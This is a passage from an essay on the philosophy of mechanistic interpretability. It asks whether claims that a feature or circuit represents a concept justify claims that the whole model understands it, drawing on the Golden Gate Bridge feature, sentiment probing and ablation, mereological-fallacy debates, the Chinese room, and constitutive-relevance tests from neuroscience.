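# At What Level Should Interpretability Claim That a Network Represents a Concept?

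## What is claimed when a network is said to represent a concept?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying how their internal parts work. Researchers pick out part of a trained network and report that the part stands for something, such as a curve, the French language, or the mood of a film review. Philosophers of neuroscience have long asked what justifies saying this about part of a brain, and when a fact about the part explains what the whole animal can do. The same questions arise for language models, the networks behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).

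### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is Anthropic's study of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity halfway through its computation and analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite such activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns, or "features". They found as many as 34 million features this way. One was most active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

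When Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's public summary, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Claude would normally say it had no physical form, but when asked about its form with the feature turned up, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, the page announcing the demonstration, the model would recommend spending ten dollars on the bridge toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

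What had Anthropic found? Here are five statements that someone might take the episode to support.

- The feature responds to the bridge.
- The feature drives talk of the bridge.
- The feature represents the bridge.
- The model represents the bridge.
- The model understands what the bridge is.

Templeton and colleagues set out to test roughly the first pair. For each feature they examined closely, they wanted to show that the relevant topic is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. To test for presence, they had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand of the feature's activations on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match. Strong activations scored very well. Weak ones did worse, and the bridge feature seemed to be weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to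 measure how reliably the feature becomes active when the bridge comes up, and left a rigorous measurement to later work.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", arguing that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the scores, because strong activations can be both accurate and rare. Templeton and colleagues argue in their defence that the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. That seems fair, but it means the name describes the feature only at its strongest activations.

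Ten times the recorded maximum is far outside the feature's normal range, so the experiment shows what the feature can make the model do, but is weaker evidence of what it normally does. It also doesn't show that Claude needs the feature to discuss the bridge. Testing that would require turning the feature off and asking Claude about the bridge. Anthropic later listed as an open question whether this kind of intervention changes behaviour reliably on quantitative tests, beyond the striking examples.

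### The parts of a transformer

Claude is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It turns each token of its input into a vector, or long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. These change with every input, while the weights, which are numbers learned during training, stay fixed when the model is in use.

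Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. Neurons work on each position separately, taking a weighted sum of the numbers there and passing the result through a simple function. Heads and neurons add their results to the vector they read from, and this running total is called the residual stream. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, liken it to a memory that heads can write to and read from. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares the process to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads some of the notes on a shared table and adds its own, and at the end the room returns one verdict. In a transformer, the verdict corresponds to a set of scores, one for each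 possible next token.

A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can pick any direction in that space, represented by a vector *d* of length one, and take the dot product *x·d* to measure how far an activation *x* extends along it. The activity of a single neuron is the special case where *d* lies along one axis. Other directions matter because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of their features with every neuron in the earlier layers and found that 82 percent of the features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. Anthropic told the public that it had found a "specific combination of neurons" for the bridge, which was more exactly a direction in the residual stream.

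A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task or part of one. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) traced a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that completes a short film review with a fitting verdict. Some heads attend to the emotional words and write a summary of them at the word "movie". Others read both the summary and the emotional words when the model produces its answer. The only level above the circuit is the behavior of the whole model, such as answering questions, refusing requests or writing code.

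### Vehicle and content

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) finds that some of the field's founding papers use the word "feature" ambiguously. In one of them, features "are connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but the same paper describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are features of dogs. Williams separates the two senses with a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in activation space, and the content is what that state represents. On a map, the inked lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

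The Golden Gate Claude page describes "millions of concepts that activate" when the model reads relevant text, which confuses directions inside the network with the things they stand for, such as the bridge. Only the directions become active, and the quantity Anthropic multiplied by ten was a number in the residual stream. From here on, "feature" means the direction or pattern inside the network, and "content" means the property or thing it stands for.

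Distinguishing contents from vehicles separates two research projects. Researchers can ask which contents a model represents, such as whether an image classifier represents dogs or just fluffy things. Or they can ask which vehicles carry a content that everyone already agrees is there. A good answer to either question can leave the other unanswered.

Many machine-learning papers also use "representation" loosely, for any pattern of activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reserve the word for internal components whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to guide appropriate behaviour. In the loose sense, every number in Claude's residual stream belongs to a representation, so finding one is not a discovery. Only the strict sense is worth arguing about, though philosophers disagree about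 what makes a state represent cats rather than, say, cat-shaped things.

### Four methods and one film review

Most of the evidence comes from four methods. Tigges and colleagues used all four to study how small language models keep track of whether a text is positive or negative. They wrote film reviews from a template, in which the reviewer either found the movie incredible and enjoyed it or found it horrible and hated it. Then they looked for one direction in the residual stream that separates the two kinds of review.

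Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a network's activations. Tigges and colleagues trained one on the activations at the review's adjective and took the classifier's weights as their direction *d*. On ordinary web text, they labelled the tokens furthest along this direction either way as positive or negative, and the labels agreed with GPT-4's judgement 89 percent of the time. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, but this does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this gap to throwing block letters into a pond. A sufficiently sophisticated instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

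Ablation removes a component to see what changes. The simplest way to ablate a direction is to replace *x* with *x − (x·d)d*, which deletes whatever lies along *d* and leaves the rest alone. Tigges and colleagues used a direction from a different search, which looks for the direction whose alteration most affects the output. They deleted it at every token and every layer of the model Pythia, then tested the model on real one-sentence reviews that it had previously classified without error. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent, where guessing would give about 50. Deleting random directions changed almost nothing. Deleting the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points. This illustrates the distinction between vehicle and content, since a comma expresses no feeling but the activation at the comma carries the feeling of the words before it.

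In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies a component's activity from one run into the other. Tigges and colleagues paired reviews of opposite sentiment and swapped only the value of *x·d*. In a smaller Pythia model, this reversed the model's verdict on real reviews 53.5 percent of the time. The same swap along the probe's direction reversed it only 16.8 percent of the time. A direction can therefore be good for reading sentiment even if changing it has a fairly weak effect on the model's verdict.

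Steering pushes behaviour one way by changing an activation *x* to *x + αd*, where α sets the strength. When Tigges and colleagues added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction, the model's continuations of a very positive review became steadily more hostile but stayed coherent. They were wary of this result because steering can force activations into ranges the model doesn't normally reach, and they trusted it partly because patching supported the same conclusion. The Golden Gate experiment also used steering, at a much higher strength.

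### Representing, having a concept, understanding

If all four methods gave positive results for the bridge, that would be good evidence that some state inside Claude carries information about the bridge and that the model uses it. This is much of what is needed to say that the state represents the bridge, but it would not show that Claude has the concept of a bridge. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and switches the heating on, but nobody says the thermostat has the concept of temperature. Having a concept, in the ordinary sense, means being able to use it in many different thoughts, such as telling a bridge from a pier, denying that something is a bridge, or wondering whether a tunnel would have been cheaper. If anything does this when Claude is talking, the obvious candidate is the whole model.

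The kind of content also matters. Williams and colleagues point out that a state might represent an object, a property, or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Representing a proposition is different from believing it. The bridge feature seems to be of the simplest kind. It picks out a topic, and no one has shown that it represents anything about the bridge that could be true or false.

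Understanding requires still more. Someone who understands what the Golden Gate Bridge is can connect facts about it and work out, for example, how closing it would affect traffic on either side of the strait. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three varieties of understanding, arranged in a hierarchy. They argue that interpretability findings make it increasingly hard to dismiss language models as mere imitators, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. How much a feature can show about understanding depends on what the lowest variety requires, which no experiment on the feature can settle.

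### From the part to the model

Anthropic reasoned in its summary that because manipulating features changes behaviour, those features are probably part of "how the model internally represents the world". The experiments were on features, but the conclusion is that the model represents something. Anthropic also says in the summary that Claude can "understand and wield" a wide range of concepts, but it bases this on what Claude is like to interact with, which is evidence about the whole model and doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Both claims may well be true, but they need different evidence.

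The technical paper argues in a similar way. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on bugs in several programming languages and inactive on the same misspelling in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues forced its activation up, the model reported an error in correct code; when they forced it down, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have given without the bug. This is better evidence than the bridge example offers, because the effect runs in both directions and fits the task. In one fragile variant, the model rewrote the code without the bug, and they took this to indicate "a deep connection between this feature and the model's understanding of bugs in code". The connection may be real, but this interpretation assumes that the model understands bugs. Elsewhere they are more careful, and warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are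 different things.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related habit. Researchers tend to assume that whatever they want to explain is organised at the level where their method happened to give results. Something similar happened with research on the board game Othello. Researchers found that a network trained to predict moves carries an internal record of the board, and that editing the record affects its predictions. The computer scientist Andrew Ng concluded that language models build world models, and connected this with a qualified claim about understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the board record and its role in prediction, and also accepts talk of world understanding if that means no more than this. It argues that claims of any wider ability need further grounds, which calling the record a world model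 does not provide.

Interpretability researchers usually gather evidence about a part of a model, such as a direction, a head or a circuit, but the conclusions they and their readers care about are often about the whole model. Connecting the two requires a further argument, which researchers often omit.

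## Can a part of a system understand anything?

Neuroscientists attributed mental lives to parts of people long before anyone attributed them to parts of language models. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker criticized this practice in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003, second edition 2022). According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their targets include Francis Crick, who held that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore, who held that it knows things, and David Marr, who held that it represents information.

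Bennett and Hacker use the term "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, for the mistake of ascribing to a part what only makes sense when said of the whole. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) give the example of an aeroplane, which flies although its engines do not. Similarly, a person needs a working brain to think, but the brain itself does not think. They argue that "the brain believes it is raining" has no clear sense, rather than that it is false, so no experiment could show it to be true.

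Some words apply both to a whole animal and to its parts. Bennett and Hacker agree that a leg can hurt and a stomach can digest, so being a part doesn't by itself stop the brain from thinking. They need another premise to show why "think" and "understand" are unlike "digest".

### Behaving as if one understood

The premise comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that it makes sense to ascribe sight, deafness or sensations only to people and to anything else that "resembles (behaves like) a living human being". Bennett and Hacker explain this by how people learn such words. A child learns "pain" partly by learning that people who cry out and clutch a knee are in pain. This link between pain and behaviour is part of what the word means, rather than a correlation someone had to discover. A brain scan can be evidence of pain only after someone has matched scans to people whose behaviour showed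 they were in pain.

Their premise is that it makes sense to say something understands only if it also makes sense to describe it as behaving in ways that show understanding. A girl who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look shows that she thinks it is there. Her prefrontal cortex can't behave in such ways, so on their premise it makes no sense to say that it understands. They are not behaviourists, since they accept that someone can be in pain without showing it.

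Bennett and Hacker say that computers don't literally calculate or remember, and they compare them to slide rules and filing cabinets. They consider it a mistake to say otherwise, though not a mereological one, because a computer is not part of an animal. To calculate, they say, one must grasp a range of concepts and know the rules one follows. The comparison with a slide rule was natural in 2006. But a current language model can explain its calculation, answer an objection and correct its own slip, and these are the kinds of behaviour that count as grounds for saying that a person understands. So either the premise allows that a whole model might understand, or the important word in Wittgenstein's remark is "living". Bennett and Hacker might well choose "living", since they say the simplest grounds for ascribing an ability are bodily activities. They would then need to explain why a body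 matters, because the point about behaviour doesn't explain it.

The premise is much harder to reject for components. An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, which doesn't resemble explaining or correcting. If understanding has to show in behaviour of those kinds, recording from a head will never reveal it.

It is less clear that a part could never qualify as understanding something. Surgeons have treated some patients by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' odd behaviour in experiments by saying that one hemisphere does not know what the other can see, and makes up a story about what the left hand is doing. Bennett and Hacker reply that this only redescribes the behaviour in misleading words. But the case is awkward for them, because when a patient says one thing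 and the patient's hand does another, it is tempting to attribute each behaviour to a different hemisphere. Whether a part can meet the criteria for understanding may depend on how it connects to the outside world, which is an empirical matter.

Bennett and Hacker also leave scientists free to use old words in new ways. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, lists the kinds of new use they allow: a derived sense, an extension by analogy, a homonym, or a metaphor. Bennett and Hacker also admit that the mereological fallacy is "not strictly a fallacy", although it leads people into bad arguments. A researcher may therefore say that an attention head "understands" plurals and define this as moving information about number from the subject to the verb. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the head could spot a misused plural,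 because that follows only from the ordinary meaning of "understands".

### Dennett's half-beliefs

As Hornsby (2000) recounts in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a related distinction in 1969 between explanations that mention people, their sensations and their activities, and explanations at "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". Suppose someone snatches a hand from a hot stove. "It hurt" explains what the person did. An account of the signals that run from the hand to the spinal cord and back explains how the arm moved, and the word "hurt" does not belong in that account. Philosophers now also use "subpersonal" for the states and processes in parts of a person or system, rather than the whole. Hornsby complains that much later work has lost sight of Dennett's original distinction, which was between levels of explanation.

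In his response to Bennett and Hacker, published in 2007 after a public debate, Dennett accepts the use of psychological words for parts of a brain. In the extracts in Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?*, he agrees that it would be a fallacy to ascribe full belief to part of a brain. He says scientists ascribe only "an attenuated sort of belief", without many of its everyday connotations, such as responsibility and comprehension. A young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she knows much about doctors. Likewise, when someone walks towards an open door, part of the brain can sort of believe that the door is there. Dennett defends this way of talking on the grounds that it has produced testable hypotheses and that engineers explain household gadgets in the same way.

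Bennett and Hacker answer that the child meets some of the ordinary criteria for belief. If someone asks her where the doctor is, she points to her father's office, and no part of a brain does anything like that. They also ask whether a half-belief would give the part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

That demand is fair, and researchers can sometimes meet it. Suppose a state "sort of believes" there is a door in the sense that seeing a doorway produces the state, and the state guides walking through the doorway. Anyone can test whether a state does this, and "believes" is then a convenient abbreviation. If nobody can say which consequences of belief remain, Bennett and Hacker are right that the word explains nothing. But Dennett's attenuated belief leaves out comprehension, among other things, so on his own account a part can have such a belief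 without understanding anything.

### Explaining a capacity by simpler ones

Dennett's tolerance for half-beliefs is part of a larger strategy for explaining capacities, the things a system can do under stated conditions. The strategy addresses an old problem with explaining vision by a little man inside the head who watches the pictures that come in from the eyes. We would still have to explain how the little man sees, and putting a second little man inside him would only repeat the problem. Anthony Kenny named this the homunculus fallacy in 1971. As Balderas Rosas describes it, Dennett's solution allows the little men but requires each to be "dumber" than the whole. Each is then divided into simpler ones until they do jobs that a machine could do. William Lycan called this approach homuncular functionalism.

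Transformers are well suited to explanations that break a capacity into simpler ones. In Tigges and colleagues' sentiment circuit, the capacity to judge a film review divides into summarising the emotional words and reading the summary. Summarising and reading still sound like jobs for a person, but they can be broken down further into operations that require no understanding of film reviews. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token by multiplying vectors, turns the scores into weights, and adds up a weighted mixture of information from those tokens.

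A successful explanation of this kind accounts for understanding in terms of parts that don't understand. If a researcher reported finding the component that understands French, someone would still have to explain how that component understands it. This is a reason to expect that only whole systems understand, and unlike Bennett and Hacker's argument, it doesn't depend on what "understand" means.

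### Figdor's literalism

In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a post about her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor rejects both the charge of nonsense and the requirement that parts be simpler. Biologists write that plants choose and neurons predict. According to literalism, such sentences are best read as literally as "the child chose", with the verb referring to the same thing in both cases. Figdor claims that evidence can settle whether they are true.

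She compares psychological words with "vision". People first understood seeing from their own case, but biologists now accept that a mantis shrimp literally sees. She thinks "deciding" and "preferring" are likewise coming to apply literally beyond humans, and that mathematical models that fit both people and simpler systems show how they are alike. She limits her claim to living things only because the current evidence goes no further, and she allows that advances in artificial intelligence may remove that limit.

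Figdor thinks philosophers wrongly assume that limits on how objects are composed also apply to activities. A thing and its parts can both rotate, for example. So she sees no rule that a person who makes decisions can't have parts that make decisions too, and concludes that homuncular functionalism is deeply mistaken to insist that each level of parts be stupider than the one above. She may be right that there is no such general rule. A committee's decision does come from its members' decisions. But this explains why the committee decided as it did and leaves open what deciding is. Explaining how anything understands French still requires reaching parts that don't understand it.

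Figdor argues for literalism largely by elimination. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of *Pieces of Mind*, she rejects readings of the sentences as nonsense, metaphor or technical jargon, and keeps the literal one. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she treats the technical reading as the strongest competitor. The reviewer notes that she leaves out the possibility that an animal's capacity might be fully cognitive and yet differ from the human one, without being a lesser version of it. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, objects that her defence assumes what it sets out to prove. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on the book, argues that most of these uses only extend the words' existing senses.

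None of this refutes literalism, but even if it is true, it gives little support to a claim that a component understands something. Literalism allows that "this feature understands bridges" could be true, but we would still need evidence that it is. Figdor's main cases involve verbs like "predict", "decide" and "cooperate", for which scientists have models with measurable quantities. It is hard to say what the corresponding model of understanding would be.

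### The Chinese room

People also reason in the opposite direction, concluding that a whole system can't understand because one part of it doesn't. The best-known example is the thought experiment in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was writing about programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program is asked whether he ate the hamburger and answers no, as a person would.

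Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some symbols with others. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are questions about a story, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. He argues that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

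Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper. They claim that the whole system understands. Searle objects that they are simply asserting the point in dispute. Good answers alone can't settle it, since he offered the room as a case of good answers without understanding.

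In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that Searle can't conclude that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese just because the man in the room doesn't. Bill the cleaner may never have sold pyjamas to Korea, but his company may still have done so. Copeland doubts that Schank's program understood anything, but he argues that the man's ignorance doesn't prove that it didn't.

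Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, without the room. Searle argued that the man would still understand no Chinese, and that the system couldn't either, "because the system is just a part of him".

This answer assumes that the memorised system is part of the man, and that the man's own report settles whether he understands. It also assumes what Copeland calls the Part-Of principle, that if someone can't understand Chinese, no part of that person can. Copeland attacks this principle with a thought experiment in which researchers program a small area of a man's cortex to prove theorems in logic, without harming his other faculties. Wires carry formulas in and send the proofs to a screen, but the man can't follow any of them. So part of him can prove theorems that he can't. If Searle says that the man can prove them, despite his denials,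 then the denials of the man who memorised the rules are also weak evidence that he doesn't understand Chinese.

The story shows that the principle fails for proving theorems. It is less certain that it fails for understanding, because a defender of Searle can say that the patch of cortex produces proofs without understanding them. But Searle's argument depends on the principle, and he gives no argument for it. Other critics doubt that the memorised system is part of him in the way his argument requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that David Cole and Ned Block each compare the case to multiple personality, with one person in the head who knows only English and another who knows only Chinese.

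Searle's case is stronger where it doesn't depend on parts and wholes. He says the memorised system knows only that one squiggle follows another, and has no idea that any of them refers to hamburgers. He also argues that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. A defender of the systems reply has to explain how the system differs from a stomach. Being a whole system isn't enough, because a stomach is one too, so the explanation has to cover how symbols come to have content.

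Searle later adapted the argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of English speakers, each doing the work of a unit or a connection. None of them knows any Chinese, and he concludes that the gym as a whole can't learn what the words mean. Copeland says the gap between part and whole is even easier to see in this version. Individual neurons in a French speaker's brain don't understand French, so we can't conclude anything about a language model from the fact that its neurons don't either.

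### Why "represents" suits parts

Bennett and Hacker object to applying "represents", "believes" and "knows" to parts of a system, but scientists routinely use "represents" this way. Smortchkova, in a review also titled *Pieces of Mind*, cites a 2009 paper whose title describes neurons in the parietal cortex as representing confidence in a decision. Most people who would object to saying that a neuron understands something would not object to that description.

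Bennett and Hacker object to saying that the brain contains maps. Neuroscientists had found that places in the visual field correspond in an orderly way to places in the visual cortex, but "to discover a mapping is not to discover a map". A map needs a reader who knows its conventions and uses it to get about. They also argue that information can be recovered from something that doesn't represent it, as when someone works out a tree's history from its rings, although nobody encoded the history there. They are right about this, so a successful probe is not enough to show that a network represents a concept.

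Bennett and Hacker's own example of a map also shows why the word "represents" can apply to parts. A map needs a reader, such as the sailor who steers by it, but doesn't have to be that reader to represent the coast. A component can likewise represent something for the rest of the network if later components use its state in the right way, and homuncular functionalism allows those components to be very simple. Understanding is different because, as Bennett and Hacker write, "the knower is also the doer". Knowledge shows in what the knower can do, so an English speaker doesn't understand a sentence just because somebody else can use it.

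So "represents" describes a job that one thing does for another, while "understands" describes a capacity of the thing itself. A network's parts can therefore represent concepts, and the whole network can perhaps understand, but neither claim implies the other.

A library's map of Lisbon represents the city, but the library doesn't know its way around Lisbon, and it would be odd to say that the library represents Lisbon. Similarly, a feature in Claude could represent the Golden Gate Bridge even if Claude doesn't understand what the bridge is. It also doesn't follow that if Claude understands French, some circuit inside it does.

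Negative findings at one level also don't settle what is true at another. A model might understand French even if none of its attention heads does. A model that can't answer a question may still contain a state that represents the answer, just as a courier can carry a sealed letter without knowing what it describes.

Some inferences from a part to the whole are valid. If one part of a machine weighs more than a tonne, so does the machine, because weights add up. To infer that a model understands bridges from the fact that one of its features represents them, a researcher would need a similar principle connecting representation in a part to understanding in the whole. That principle would have to refer to what the rest of the model does with the feature.

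## When does a part explain what the whole can do?

Neuroscientists also have to connect facts about an animal's parts with facts about the whole animal, and in simple cases they succeed. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when someone touches it on the head. The touch makes two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, fire, and they signal through other neurons to the motor neurons, which make the muscles contract. This explanation leaves out other parts of the worm, such as its gut.

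Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), use the worm as their main example. They define a mechanism as a group of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon, here the worm's backing away. A part is constitutively relevant to the phenomenon if it belongs to that mechanism. A mechanistic explanation describes the relevant parts and how they work together, whereas a historical explanation might cite the worm's evolution. A language model's ability to answer questions about capitals can likewise be explained by the circuits it uses now or by the training that produced the ability.

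Craver and colleagues point out that a mechanism in the worm is always a mechanism for some particular thing the worm does. Likewise, it makes little sense to ask whether an attention head is relevant to a model without specifying a capacity, such as replying in French when the user writes in French.

### Craver's two-way test

Carl Craver first proposed mutual manipulability, a test for constitutive relevance, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. He based it on experiments that neuroscientists already do. Under the test, ALML's firing is constitutively relevant to the worm's backing away if three conditions hold.

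- ALML is part of the worm.
- Some change to ALML's firing changes the worm's backing away. A researcher might silence ALML and find that a touched worm stays put, or pass a current into ALML and find that an untouched worm reverses. These are bottom-up experiments.
- Some change to the worm's backing away changes ALML's firing. A researcher might tap the worm's head and record from ALML as the worm reverses. This is a top-down experiment.

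Craver's example of blood flow, which Baumgartner and Casini (2025) quote in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, shows why he wanted both directions. Blood flow in the brain increases when someone performs a mental task. But preventing the increase would not stop the person from doing the task, so Craver concludes that the increase isn't part of the mechanism. Similarly, a successful probe on a language model may detect something the model doesn't need for its task.

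### Why nobody can intervene on a whole alone

Craver's test relies on the philosopher James Woodward's idea of an ideal intervention. When testing whether X affects Y, an ideal intervention on X can affect Y only through X. Suppose doctors want to know whether lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. They can't find out by using a drug that also thins the blood, because the thinning might itself prevent strokes.

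Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that no top-down experiment can meet this standard. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, their tissue collapses, and the leaves fold. An ideal top-down intervention would have to change the folding and affect the potassium only through the folding. But the folding consists of what the plant's parts do, so any intervention that changes it must also change some of those parts.

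If the touch changes the part by changing the folding, or the folding by changing the part, then a whole and its own part are cause and effect, which most philosophers in this debate reject. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaker to speak its first half. The only other possibility is that the touch changes both along separate paths. But then it resembles the drug that also thins the blood, and it isn't an ideal intervention on the folding.

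The argument doesn't apply to bottom-up experiments, because a part can change while the whole stays the same. A chemical that blocks the potassium channels could be a good intervention. But Baumgartner and Gebharter read Craver's conditions as both necessary and sufficient. Since nobody can meet the top-down condition, no part of anything would then be constitutively relevant to what the whole does, which is absurd.

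The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini replies, in the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, that scientists do top-down experiments all the time, so something must be wrong with the objection. Someone who pushes a shopping cart pushes the groceries in it with the same push. He suggests that researchers intervene on the input to the whole, which then affects the parts. Beate Krickel defends the objection in the comments, arguing that Woodward's theory deals with variables and that the cart and the groceries are different variables. Woodward's definition can include an exception for wholes and their parts, but then researchers must already know that something is a constituent before they use the experiment to show it.

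### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver, Glennan and Povich describe the same experiments differently, much as Piccinini suggests. Backing away is a process that begins with a tap and ends with a reversal, and nobody intervenes on the process as a whole. In a top-down experiment, the researcher delivers the tap (the input) and looks for its effect on ALML. In a bottom-up experiment, the researcher changes ALML and looks for an effect on the reversal (the output). The tap, ALML's firing and the reversal are separate events, so one can cause another in the ordinary way.

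This also makes sense of everyday talk about a part affecting the whole. Craver and Bechtel (2007) already argued that apparent causation between levels mixes causal and constitutive relations. For example, saying that the Golden Gate Bridge feature makes Claude talk about the bridge means that the feature causes later events inside Claude that are part of Claude's talking.

The new test, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions, which together are sufficient for constitutive relevance.

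- Inhibition: if the researcher taps the worm's head while silencing ALML, the reversal changes or doesn't happen.
- Stimulation: if the researcher stimulates ALML, the worm reverses.
- Top-down detection: when a tap makes the worm reverse, ALML fires.
- Matching: the activity that the researcher silences or stimulates is of the same kind as the activity that the tap produces, and falls in an overlapping range.

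Matching is necessary because two procedures can both "activate" a neuron yet produce different activities. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and a researcher makes the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. The researcher can't infer what the bursts do from the effect of steady firing. The amount of activity must match too. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, but it can't kill the neuron, as extreme stimulation can. Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet say in general what counts as the same kind of activity or as enough overlap.

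If ALML passes, they conclude that the tap affects ALML, which in turn affects the reversal. They call this relation causal betweenness and hold that constitutive relevance consists in it. The experiments are only evidence of causal betweenness and can miss parts that have it.

If a surgeon removes one of a person's two kidneys, the other can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma by itself, and the concentration stays normal unless something puts the body under strain. The inhibition experiment would therefore fail to detect that the removed kidney had been doing part of the work. Networks can compensate for an ablation in a similar way, so an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the component was irrelevant.

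The test also misses parts that do their job by staying the same. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Without the bracket, pedalling wouldn't move the bicycle. But nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and it doesn't change when the rider pedals. Craver and colleagues still count it as part of the mechanism.

### What the repair gives up

Baumgartner and Casini object that the new test can't show that a part is irrelevant. A part that fails the test might still be relevant, as a kidney is. In 2007 Craver wanted to distinguish good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones, and he held that a good one describes all and only the relevant parts. The new test gives no grounds for excluding the increase in blood flow. Interpretability researchers also need grounds for excluding parts. When Tigges and colleagues described a circuit of nine attention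 heads in GPT-2 small, they implied that the model's other 135 heads matter much less to the task.

Baumgartner and Casini also object that the repair turns constitution into causation. Craver originally wanted a non-causal relation between wholes and parts. In the new test, an input affects a part, and the part affects an output, which is ordinary causation. None of the experiments changes the phenomenon itself. A tap changes only the input, whereas changing how the worm responds to taps would require something like rewiring its brain. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the test reduces constitution to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another by way of a third. But she doesn't think this undermines mechanistic research, because in her view its explanatory power comes from good methods for studying complex causal structures.

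The loss seems tolerable for interpretability. A researcher who shows that a feature mediates between French questions and French replies has learned something about how the model produces those replies, whatever philosophers call the relation. But the relation is between the feature and some inputs and outputs, so it doesn't justify concluding that the whole model has a property because one of its parts does.

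Baumgartner and Casini's most useful objection for experimenters is a case in which a part meets all four conditions without carrying anything from input to output. The system has two routes, one through the part and one around it, and three possible background states.

- In one state the part is always active, whatever the input, and the output depends on it. Inhibiting the part therefore changes the output.
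- In another state, stimulating the part produces the output, but the input has no effect on the part.
- In the remaining state the input activates the part, but the output depends only on the other route.

Each experiment succeeds when run in the right state, but the input does not affect the output through the part in any state. The case is artificial, but researchers could easily make a similar mistake with a language model by ablating a feature on short prompts, steering with it in long conversations, and recording it on web text. A better test is to hold the background fixed, block the other route, and check whether changing the input still changes the output.

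### No De-Coupling

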